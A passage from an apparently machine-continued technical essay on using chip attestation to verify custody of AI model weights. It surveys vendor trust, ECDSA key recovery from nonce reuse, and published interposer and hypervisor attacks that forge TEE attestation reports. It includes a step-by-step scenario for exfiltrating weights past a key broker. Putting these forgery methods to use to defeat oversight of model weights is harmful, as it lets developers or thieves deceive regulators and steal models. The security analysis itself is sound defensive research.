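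Some companies fill several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, runs them in its own cloud and trains its Gemini models on them. If a Google chip signed a report about a Google model in a Google data center, the signature would add very little to Google's own assurance. It would help Google detect a rogue employee. A false report might require several departments to cooperate, but management could instruct them all to do so.

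Another company would still manufacture the chips, and an Intel or AMD processor in the same server could sign its own part of the evidence. But neither would necessarily provide evidence of what the AI chip did with the weights. To restore real independence, someone outside Google would need a power that Google couldn't override, such as control of a share of the decryption key.

A vendor's independence is less clear when it has invested in the developer. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which uses their chips and clouds. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and NVIDIA has invested in both developers. A developer can also gain a stake in a vendor. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, if the two met certain targets. A developer with a minority stake can't order AMD to forge a report, but each company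 would gain from the other's success.

The best reason to believe such a vendor is that banks, hospitals and governments also rely on its signatures, and many of them would leave if they learned that it had forged one. The risk of losing so much business is a strong deterrent to a large or careless deception, which many people could discover. It is a weaker one to forging a few reports for a single regulator, because the vendor might expect never to be caught.

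A checker could ask each signer to disclose its investments in the developer and any large contracts with it, and could reject a verification service run by an investor. It can't easily reject chips made by an investor, because a frontier developer has few alternatives. Besides the vendor's signature, it would therefore need evidence from someone else, such as an inventory of chips compiled by inspectors.

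### Governments that can compel a signature

A government could order a vendor to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to create software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a locked iPhone. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no appeal court decided whether the order was lawful. A chip maker that signs its own firmware could receive a similar order.

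Other laws allow for more secrecy. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government issue notices requiring telecommunications operators, a broad category that includes many online services, to maintain the ability to give it access. Recipients may not reveal a notice without permission. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. It is uncertain whether any of these powers would cover a chip's attestation key, but a foreign checker could not rule this out from the vendor's public statements.

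Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. A Chinese official checking an American developer would have to consider that the US government might put pressure on all three, and that it might want the hidden copy of the weights for itself. The US government also owns part of Intel, having agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10%. It said it would be a passive owner without a board seat, and the shares give it no access to signing keys, but a rival state might still doubt Intel's independence. American officials would have the same doubts about reports signed by Chinese chips.

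### The back-door dispute and location checks

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide documents, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It published no evidence of a back door.

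NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. Its security chief then published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", arguing that a hidden control would give hackers a weakness to exploit. This is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't let anyone confirm that NVIDIA hasn't. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* scanned about four million register locations on an H100 in confidential mode and found 1,042 that still returned non-zero values to the host. NVIDIA may need them for ordinary management, but it has not published what they all do, and the paper urged it to explain them.

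The American proposals that prompted China's questions have since advanced. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are, in order to catch smuggling. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the responsible US agency has too few resources to police smuggling. The draft would allow for inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

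A location signal can rest on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge and times the signed reply:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signed reply to a challenge within 10 milliseconds means that the signer is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Forwarding the challenge to a more distant chip would add delay, but someone who had the chip's key could answer from nearby. The check therefore depends, like attestation, on the key staying secret. It would help a checker confirm that declared chips are in the declared region, but it would not detect weights stored on an ordinary drive.

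The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him in private technical discussions that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

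In July 2026, a news item reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills would be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his support was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the defence package, and that the package's text could appear within days. Congress had not yet passed the package.

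Supporters say the law would not create the hidden controls that China fears. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. That wording doesn't stop a vendor from adding one voluntarily or another law from requiring one. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, verified before a chip could connect. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a remote control over the chip.

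Even a location check that does only what its vendor claims might make it harder for rival countries to verify where each other's model weights are kept. It would give the United States better evidence of where chips are, but could make China less willing to accept evidence from the same vendors.

### Opening the design and spreading the trust

Publishing the design of the root of trust lets outsiders look for weaknesses and back doors. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped to start, has published a complete design for a small security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open design for a security block that companies can build into larger processors. Caliptra can require both the vendor and the machine's owner to sign its firmware. If an outside custodian held the owner's signing key, the vendor could not install a special version without the custodian's signature.

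An open design doesn't show that the factory followed it, or that nobody kept a copy of the secrets loaded into the hardware. It also covers only part of the machine, so the rest of a GPU's firmware could still mishandle the weights after an open security block has started it correctly.

Independent reviewers can examine closed firmware under a confidentiality agreement. Google's security researchers have reviewed AMD's security processor and Intel's TDX with the vendors' help, and found flaws in both. But Google is itself a frontier developer, so it would be an awkward reviewer for a custody check on itself or a rival. Outside reviewers have also examined AWS's Nitro system. The Open Compute Project, an industry body, runs a scheme in which approved firms review firmware and publish results tied to the firmware's hash. A custody check would need such a result for every firmware version that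 appears in an attestation report.

Counting the known flaws in firmware is a poor substitute for reviewing it. Intel (2026) says that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware between 2023 and 2025 than Intel did in its own. AMD's firmware could be worse, or AMD and outside researchers could have looked harder. Intel also has an obvious interest in the comparison.

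Signatures from several vendors sound like a safeguard, but the usual combination of an AMD CPU and an NVIDIA GPU doesn't work that way. Each chip vouches mainly for itself, and both handle plaintext weights. If either vendor's protection fails, the weights may escape. Suppose each vendor independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

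If an attacker had to compromise two vendors, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of success would be 0.05² = 0.25%. This would require two chips from different vendors that check the same fact. NVIDIA's boards sometimes include a Microchip controller that authenticates the GPU's early firmware, as the GPU's own start-up code does. That guards against some failures, but it would not stop NVIDIA from misusing its own signing authority. Signatures from companies in rival countries would give better protection against one government's orders.

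Rivals could also take apart chips chosen at random from a large shipment, and the earlier formula for random storage checks would give their chance of finding an altered one. If 1% of the chips were altered, taking apart 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a developer might need only two altered servers, or 16 chips, to run a hidden copy. In the earlier fleet of 80,000 GPUs, taking apart 300 would give only about a 6% chance of finding any of those 16. Inspecting the chips also wouldn't reveal that the vendor had kept a copy of the chips' secrets.

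Joint manufacture could address that last problem. Each side could load its own random number into the chip, and the chip could hash the two together to produce its secret. Neither side would know the result, and both would sign the certificate for the matching public key. They would still have to agree that the chip combined the numbers correctly and had no hidden way to reveal them. This might be practical for a small security chip or a few hundred monitoring devices. It would be much harder for GPUs, because rival states would need access to the leading company's most valuable designs.

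### If the signature algorithm fails

All these arrangements assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. AMD's chips sign with ECDSA, an algorithm based on elliptic curves, and Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands* lists ECDSA for both of the company's types of TEE. AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA, an older algorithm that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

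In ECDSA, the private key is a secret number d. The public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve and dG means adding G to itself d times. Calculating Q from d is easy, but no published method can work back from Q to d in a practical time on an ordinary computer. To sign a report whose hash is z, the chip picks a random number k and calculates, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number:

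r = x-coordinate of kG

s = (z + r × d) / k

The checker calculates (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. For a correct signature this equals kG, so its x-coordinate should match r. Changing the report changes z, so the x-coordinate no longer matches r.

The random number k must be secret and different each time. If a careless vendor's chip used the same k for two reports, anyone could calculate k from the two signatures and then d:

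k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁ × k − z₁) / r

Sony reused k, a number that should be random and secret for each signature, when it signed software for the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers showed that this exposed the company's private key. A chip's hidden random number generator could also repeat k, by accident or on purpose. Checkers can look for repeated values of r, the part of the signature computed from k, but they couldn't detect values of k that look random but that the vendor can predict.

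A sufficiently large quantum computer could recover the private key d from the public key Q and could also break RSA. Someone who recovered a chip's private key could forge that chip's reports, and someone who recovered the vendor's private root key could forge certificates for any number of chips.

Conventional mathematics may also advance faster than planners expected. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

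Chip makers have begun to move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Intel says it was the first CPU vendor to build post-quantum-ready cryptography into its platforms, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that post-quantum cryptography is part of Intel's plans for TDX. Intel will drop SGX, its older technology for protecting individual programs, from processors after Diamond Rapids. TDX currently uses a small SGX program to sign its reports, so Intel will have to replace that program anyway.

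The main US standard for quantum-resistant signatures is ML-DSA, whose security depends on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Its strongest version produces signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA on AMD's curve. AMD's entire report is about one kilobyte, so vendors will have to change report formats and the software that reads them. During the transition, a chip could sign each report with both algorithms. A checker that required both signatures would be safe from forged signatures unless an attacker broke both algorithms.

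Chips already in data centres are harder to fix. New firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum key from the existing fused secret, but the chip's permanent start-up code would still check that firmware using the vendor's older signature scheme. An attacker who could forge those signatures might be able to load malicious firmware and expose the new key too. A checker may eventually have to reject whole generations of hardware, even though AMD's root certificates are valid for 25 years.

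Attackers can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. In attested key release, the broker encrypts the data key with a one-time public key. A thief who recorded that message and copied the encrypted weights could recover the model if someone later broke the public-key algorithm. Brokers should therefore adopt post-quantum encryption before vendors finish replacing their signatures, at least for models that will still be dangerous in ten years.

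A custody claim needs evidence going back to the first useful weights, so old attestation reports must remain trustworthy. If someone breaks ECDSA in 2030, a developer could forge a convincing report dated 2026. A checker can prepare for this by putting a hash of every report in a transparency log and giving copies of the log's root to several organisations now. Those copies would later show that a report existed before anyone could forge it, provided the hash function remained secure.

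## Experiments with physical access to the machine

An attacker can forge an attestation report without breaking a signature algorithm. In 2025 and 2026, university researchers published four attacks that used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. For each attack, they opened a server to install the interposer and also controlled the server's system software.

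| Attack | Systems tested | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and a signing key from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
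| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Forged TDX measurements and the contents of other virtual machines |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

### From WireTap to DDRop

WireTap and Battering RAM became public within days of each other in autumn 2025. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the WireTap device from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The device recorded the traffic between processor and memory without changing it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer who builds TEE networks, says the attack takes less than 45 minutes. The team extracted a key and used it to forge attestation reports that passed Intel's own verification software. One forged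 report let them join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps data private, and receive a secret meant only for genuine TEEs.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham, altered memory traffic rather than only recording it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that its device behaved normally while the server started, so it passed the start-up checks, and then redirected protected addresses to memory the attacker controlled. This exposed protected data on Intel's processors and, on AMD's, let the researchers add a back door to a virtual machine that still passed attestation.

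The WireTap team extended its work to DDR5 memory in October 2025. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes tests on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor. An earlier study had put the cost of equipment for such work at about $170,000, but the team used tweezers, a soldering iron and outdated test instruments. They extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys while Intel's service still gave that machine its best security rating. With that key, they could sign reports for any software on any computer. According to the engineer's review, the attack took about 15 minutes, and one forged report verified at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

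On the AMD machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key belonging to a program in a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. They did not extract AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's attestation keys are held in main memory, where an interposer can expose them. AMD's attestation keys stay in the security processor, although Shen and Qin used software alone to obtain the secret from which those keys are derived on Milan chips.

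The TEE.fail equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a compact board that works at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory silently discard selected writes, so the processor goes on using old data. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour. The team told Intel and AMD in advance and has published the board's design.

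On Intel TDX, the team used the board to overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The chip then signed a report that gave the measurement of a trusted program, although the machine was running something else. This didn't require stealing a key. The team could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory, and restore the original settings so that its attestation looked unchanged.

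### Why encrypted memory was not enough

These processors encrypt each small block of memory with a function of three inputs:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

While the encryption key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value recurs. If a program stores only a few possible values at an address, the observer can gradually work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Signing software is vulnerable because it uses the same small set of numbers repeatedly. Model weights would be much harder to read this way because a block of them rarely repeats, so a thief would do better to try to steal a cryptographic key.

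Memory encryption on these servers also lacks freshness, meaning the processor can't check whether a block contains the latest data written to it. An old block still decrypts correctly. Battering RAM and DDRop both exploit this.

Intel's original SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because it changed the encryption on every write and could detect old data, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these safeguards on servers to protect up to a terabyte. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example would have needed about 2,000 times the original limit.

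The arithmetic shows why restoring freshness is expensive. If each 64-byte block had its own seven-byte version counter, a terabyte of memory would need:

10¹² / 64 × 7 bytes ≈ 109 gigabytes of counters

The counters would not fit on the processor, so it would have to store them in memory and protect them from replay as well. Every access to the weights could then require several more memory accesses.

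### Running GPU work outside any TEE

Data-centre GPUs keep their memory inside the chip's package, where a device made for a memory slot can't reach it. None of the four experiments extracted an NVIDIA key, but Chuang and colleagues still passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no TEE protection.

A checker relies on the CPU's report to show which machine a GPU is attached to. Chuang and colleagues forged that report and combined it with a GPU report from a different computer. The GPU report had a genuine NVIDIA signature and passed NVIDIA's check, but the GPU it described wasn't doing the work. They demonstrated the attack on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model.

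The effect on attested key release is easiest to see with the insurer from the earlier example. The broker refused its engineer's altered software because the measurement began 4fa9 and the manifest accepted only 7c1e. Now suppose the engineer has extracted an attestation key from one of the insurer's Intel servers:

1. The engineer starts an ordinary program outside any TEE and contacts the broker.
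2. The broker sends a fresh challenge.
3. The program creates a one-time key pair and signs a report containing the challenge, the public key and the measurement 7c1e.
4. The program attaches a genuine report from a correctly configured GPU elsewhere.
5. The broker finds everything in order and seals the data key to the program's public key.
6. The program decrypts the weights and writes them to a disk.

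The challenge and the one-time key still work as designed, but both rely on the chip's signature, which the engineer can now forge. Requiring proof that the CPU and GPU are bound together probably wouldn't help either, if that proof comes from the forged CPU report.

A dishonest developer could deceive a regulator in the same way. A few properly configured GPUs, perhaps rented, would supply genuine reports while the real service ran on other machines. More frequent challenges wouldn't expose the deception, because the developer could use the same GPUs to answer all of them.

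The attack also defeats joint control of the decryption key, because a TEE combines the developer's and the custodian's shares. A developer that could forge that TEE's report would receive the custodian's share in ordinary memory and could assemble the whole key. The developer could then read even weights that had stayed inside TEEs since the start of training.

Intel TDX has a stronger memory protection mode called cryptographic integrity. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers showed the attacks on other customers' virtual machines only in the default mode. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the stronger mode doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. A custody check examines the developer's own virtual machine, so this forgery is the more relevant attack.

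### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that physical attacks of this kind are outside the stated scope of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD therefore plans no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a software patch for the processor) can change how existing chips encrypt memory, so affected servers will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

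The exclusion makes sense for the customers these products were designed for. Stronger memory protection would slow everyone's work to stop an attack that few people could carry out. The engineer's review describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to get equipment past all this and install it in a particular server, probably leaving traces or witnesses. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

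Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, calls it a bad idea to remove the host entirely from the list of trusted parties. In remarks quoted in the review, Glaze gives the technology a more modest aim, which is to make it too expensive to compel a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

Guards and locks don't stop a developer from tampering with servers in its own data centre. Its engineers can take a server out of service and practise the attack for weeks. At $1,000, the equipment would cost about 0.001% of the $78 million reported for training GPT-4. The main remaining deterrent is that an employee might reveal the attack, but only a few people need to take part.

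*TEE.fail* found a similar mismatch in blockchain networks, where anyone with a valid attestation report could join from any location. The operators had physical access to their machines and a financial motive to cheat. According to the engineer's review, every affected network that published a response either already had further controls on who could join or added them. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party host the machine, rather than a party with a reason to cheat.

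### Proving who hosts the machine

A checker who accepts that advice needs evidence of who hosts each machine, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't provide it. The engineer's review gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone can run that firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestation evidence carries the company's own signature, and Google was reportedly working on a way to tie reports to its machines.

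Four schemes add evidence about the host:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the host | Processors covered | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP | None published |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | None published |
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud company, through a separate security chip | Tested on Intel TDX | About 550 milliseconds with a physical chip, 300 with a virtual one |
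| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | About 5 milliseconds |

AMD's VLEK signing key is poorly suited to a custody check because its certificate names a cloud company instead of a chip, so a checker can't match it to an inventory. AMD also appears to offer the key only to cloud companies.

With Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner signs a statement containing an identifier that also appears in Intel's certificate for the machine, and a checker confirms that the two match. The engineer's review said that Intel hadn't yet released the necessary tools, but Sakurai's later paper says they now ship with Intel's attestation software. The identifier changes when the owner resets the machine to factory settings. If the owner does this after a suspected break-in, a report signed with a key stolen before the reset no longer matches a current endorsement.

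TEE Anchor works similarly across several vendors' chips. The organisation that manages a machine reads the chip's identifier from evidence signed by the vendor and puts it in a certificate of its own. A checker verifies the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifiers. The extra step took 5.2 milliseconds on a TDX machine in Google's cloud and 5.5 on an SGX machine in Microsoft's. Sakurai used an emulator for Arm, whose confidential computing hardware wasn't yet available. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate in under 10 milliseconds, without waiting for the chip vendor.

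*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more complicated deception, in which a developer runs a virtual machine on its own premises and forwards questions about the host to an honest server in a cloud data centre. The answers would all be genuine but would describe different machines. The scheme prevents this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer started and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPM. The virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's signing key in its report, and that key works only if the host started approved software. The checker then compares the report with the TPM's record.

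Rezabek and colleagues built the scheme on Google servers with Intel's TDX. It doesn't yet work on AMD's processors, which lack the registers needed to record software that loads after launch. Rezabek and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge the processor's signature. Someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a report that includes the hash of a rented cloud machine's TPM key. A checker should therefore also require the cloud company to list its chips' identifiers.

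The longer delays of *Proof of Cloud*, which Sakurai presents as a disadvantage compared with TEE Anchor, hardly matter for a custody check. If a checker sends a challenge every five minutes, 550 milliseconds is about 0.2% of the interval. The more important difference is that *Proof of Cloud* also provides evidence about the host's software, while TEE Anchor relies on fewer components that could have flaws.

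A list of approved chips makes an interposer attack harder. Without the list, a developer could buy a used server, extract its key at leisure and use that key to sign reports for its whole fleet. Because Intel's certificate ties each key to a particular chip, the list means the developer has to steal a key from a listed server, which requires physical access to a machine that someone else is supposed to be guarding.

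### When the host is not independent

All four schemes identify an organisation and leave the checker to decide whether to trust it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company won't attack its own machines because it would lose more in reputation than it gained. Sakurai likewise excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organisation's machines. A developer that runs its own data centre could quickly set up TEE Anchor and certify every chip it owns. The certificates would be valid and the comparison would succeed, but the checker would learn only that the developer vouches for itself.

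Some companies rent locked space in another firm's data centre and send in their own technicians. If a developer did this, a certificate naming the landlord would be misleading, because the developer's staff could still open the servers. A checker should ask who can touch the hardware unsupervised, and whether that includes the developer's employees or contractors.

A developer might also extract a key from a server it owns before selling the server to the company that will host it. Both papers assume that a machine arrives uncompromised or that the host clears the machine's old keys. On Intel machines, the host could perform a factory reset before issuing a certificate, and the checker could require proof of the new identifier.

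An honest host can also lose control of a machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. For secrets such as weights, adding hosts increases this risk, because the engineer's review points out that each operator holding a secret is another place where it can leak. If five organisations hosted a model and each had an independent 2% chance of a physical breach, the chance of at least one would be:

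1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper, offers an alternative to self-endorsement. Several organisations maintain a signed register of chips and their locations, and a majority must approve each addition. At the time of the engineer's review, the alliance relied on human witnesses who checked the hardware in person. The register suits a custody check better than an owner's signature, but in-person checks are slow. If each server took ten minutes, one team would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to register the earlier fleet of 10,000. Several teams could share the work, but they would have to return when servers were replaced.

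### Seals, cameras and inspections

A developer that insists on hosting its own machines could accept physical monitoring by outsiders. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for servers on a company's premises if the servers had tamper-evident enclosures and kept records of intrusions. Such measures would have to detect even a visit of a few minutes, because a stolen key remains useful after the interposer is removed.

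A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of simple seals and found ways to defeat them all, often within minutes and with ordinary tools. Better-trained inspectors would have detected many of the attacks. Nuclear inspectors therefore combine seals with cameras, so that someone who defeats one still has to get past the other.

Enclosures that react to intrusion give stronger protection. IBM has long sold banks security modules in casings that detect drilling and erase the keys inside. In 2001 researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from one of these modules through a flaw in its software, without breaching the casing. A security module is small and produces little heat, whereas a server with eight GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts and needs large openings for cooling. Researchers in Germany have tried monitoring radio waves inside a server's metal case, because the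 waves change measurably when someone inserts even a thin needle. Nobody has shown that such a system would work across a fleet of AI servers against an owner determined to defeat it.

Cameras can show that someone opened a server, but they may not show why. A technician who replaces a faulty memory module makes almost the same movements as one who installs an interposer. The footage also has to reach the checker without passing through equipment that the developer could alter.

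Inspections after a key has been extracted are weaker still. An inspector who opened 300 of the 10,000 servers at random would have a 3% chance of choosing the one server from which the developer had extracted a key. Even if the inspector chose that server, they would probably find nothing, because the developer could have removed the interposer months earlier.

The most promising arrangement for a developer's own site would connect the seals to the certificates. Outside inspectors would examine each server, reset its keys, seal the case and sign a certificate for its chip. If a sensor detected that someone had opened the case, the inspectors would withdraw the certificate at once, and the key broker would refuse that machine until they had examined and reset it again. The inspectors would have to control the sensors and the key used to sign the certificates.

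Repairs would make this expensive. If technicians had to open each server once every two years, a fleet of 10,000 would need 5,000 supervised openings a year, or about 14 a day. The developer would need inspectors living near every site, and would have to let them watch repairs to its most valuable machines.

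## Experiments with software attacks and side channels

A developer that hosts its own servers may be able to defeat their protection without opening them. In 2026 researchers published a series of attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that require only control of the hypervisor and sometimes of the boot firmware (the BIOS or UEFI), which sets up a server when it starts. AMD treats both as hostile in its threat model, so it can't dismiss these attacks as out of scope the way it dismissed interposer attacks.

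| Attack | Processors tested | Control needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | EPYC 7413 (Milan, Zen 3) | Host system and boot firmware | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| Fabricked | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Reads and changes memory, forges measurements |
| BREAKFAST | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Switches on debug mode, forges measurements |
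| Staleus | AMD Zen server processors | Hypervisor | Reads and changes memory, forges a virtual machine's protected records |
| Mior | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor, boot firmware and an attached device | Reads and changes memory, forges measurements |
| Skyfall | EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Reads secrets, including a disk-encryption key |

Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive AMD designs.

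### Misdirecting the security processor

SEV-SNP keeps a table in main memory that records who owns each page of memory, and the hardware checks it to keep the hypervisor out of pages that belong to protected virtual machines. The security processor fills in this table at start-up. The processor's writes travel over a network inside the chip, and because motherboards differ, AMD lets the boot firmware configure part of that network.

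*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that hostile boot firmware could misdirect those writes. The security processor finished without an error, but the real table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there. The researchers used this to switch a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation. Each try had a 50% chance of working, and the virtual machine couldn't detect the failures. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of fewer than two tries and 1.59 milliseconds.

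In a second test, they recorded the measurement of a harmless virtual machine and gave it to a malicious one. They succeeded every time without obtaining the attestation key, because the genuine chip signed the false measurement. The engineer at the insurer in the earlier example could therefore run the altered software, 4fa9, and present a report for 7c1e.

Three related attacks followed, also from ETH Zurich. In one, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor makes the security processor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, change settings that the hypervisor can't change itself. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always succeeded. Another, *Staleus*, described on the researchers' project site (XCA, 2026), makes the security processor work with outdated copies of data in memory.

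According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the Mior attack misdirects the security processor's traffic to a device that the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers used a graphics card and read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. AI servers contain many such devices, so needing one is hardly an obstacle. The attack also worked when AMD's option for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was switched on. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be affected too, but they had no suitable machines to test.

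AMD has fixed Fabricked, but Mior exploits a separate flaw and works on firmware from before and after that fix. For Mior, AMD lists new security firmware dated August 12 and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. AMD acknowledged the BREAKFAST findings and issued two vulnerability records. Giersfeld and colleagues proposed a stopgap for each cause and broader changes to how the chip's internal network identifies trusted requests.

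*SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, describes how privileged software can sample data that it has no permission to read in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attack builds on flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the fixes. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, but they had modified its operating system to pause while the key was in the processor's registers (its working storage). They say a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared.

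That result matters for model weights because the serving software handles a data key in much the same way. AMD lists processor updates (microcode) for Skyfall that are also dated August 12, and it planned to give server makers platform firmware in November.

In January, *StackWarp* (2026) described another software attack, which lets the host alter how a program runs inside a protected virtual machine. AMD issued updates with higher version numbers to address it.

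### Keys that change with the firmware

Those version numbers are central to AMD's defence against old flaws. In early versions of SEV, each chip had one attestation key that never changed. An attacker could reinstall old, flawed firmware, extract the key, and forge reports showing the latest firmware version. SEV-SNP therefore gives each firmware version its own key.

Shen and Qin describe the method. The chip starts from its fused secret and hashes it repeatedly:

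T₂₅₅ = the fused secret

T₂₅₄ = H(T₂₅₅), T₂₅₃ = H(T₂₅₄), and so on down to T₀

The chip derives the attestation key for version v from a secret, Tᵥ, and repeats the process for each layer of firmware. Anyone who has Tᵥ can apply H to get the previous version's secret, but reversing H is infeasible. Suppose version 10 has a flaw that version 11 fixes. An attacker who reinstalls version 10 and takes it over can learn T₁₀ and calculate T₉, but can't calculate T₁₁. The attacker's forgeries therefore fail if the checker requires version 11.

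MilanLaunchy tests this defence. It exploits a flaw in how Milan chips load encrypted firmware to run unauthorised code on the security processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 with few details. The flaw is in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware that triggers it. AMD responded by raising the version number on later firmware. Shen and Qin judged that this works against MilanLaunchy when it is used on its own, because the attacker gets only the keys for the oldest version.

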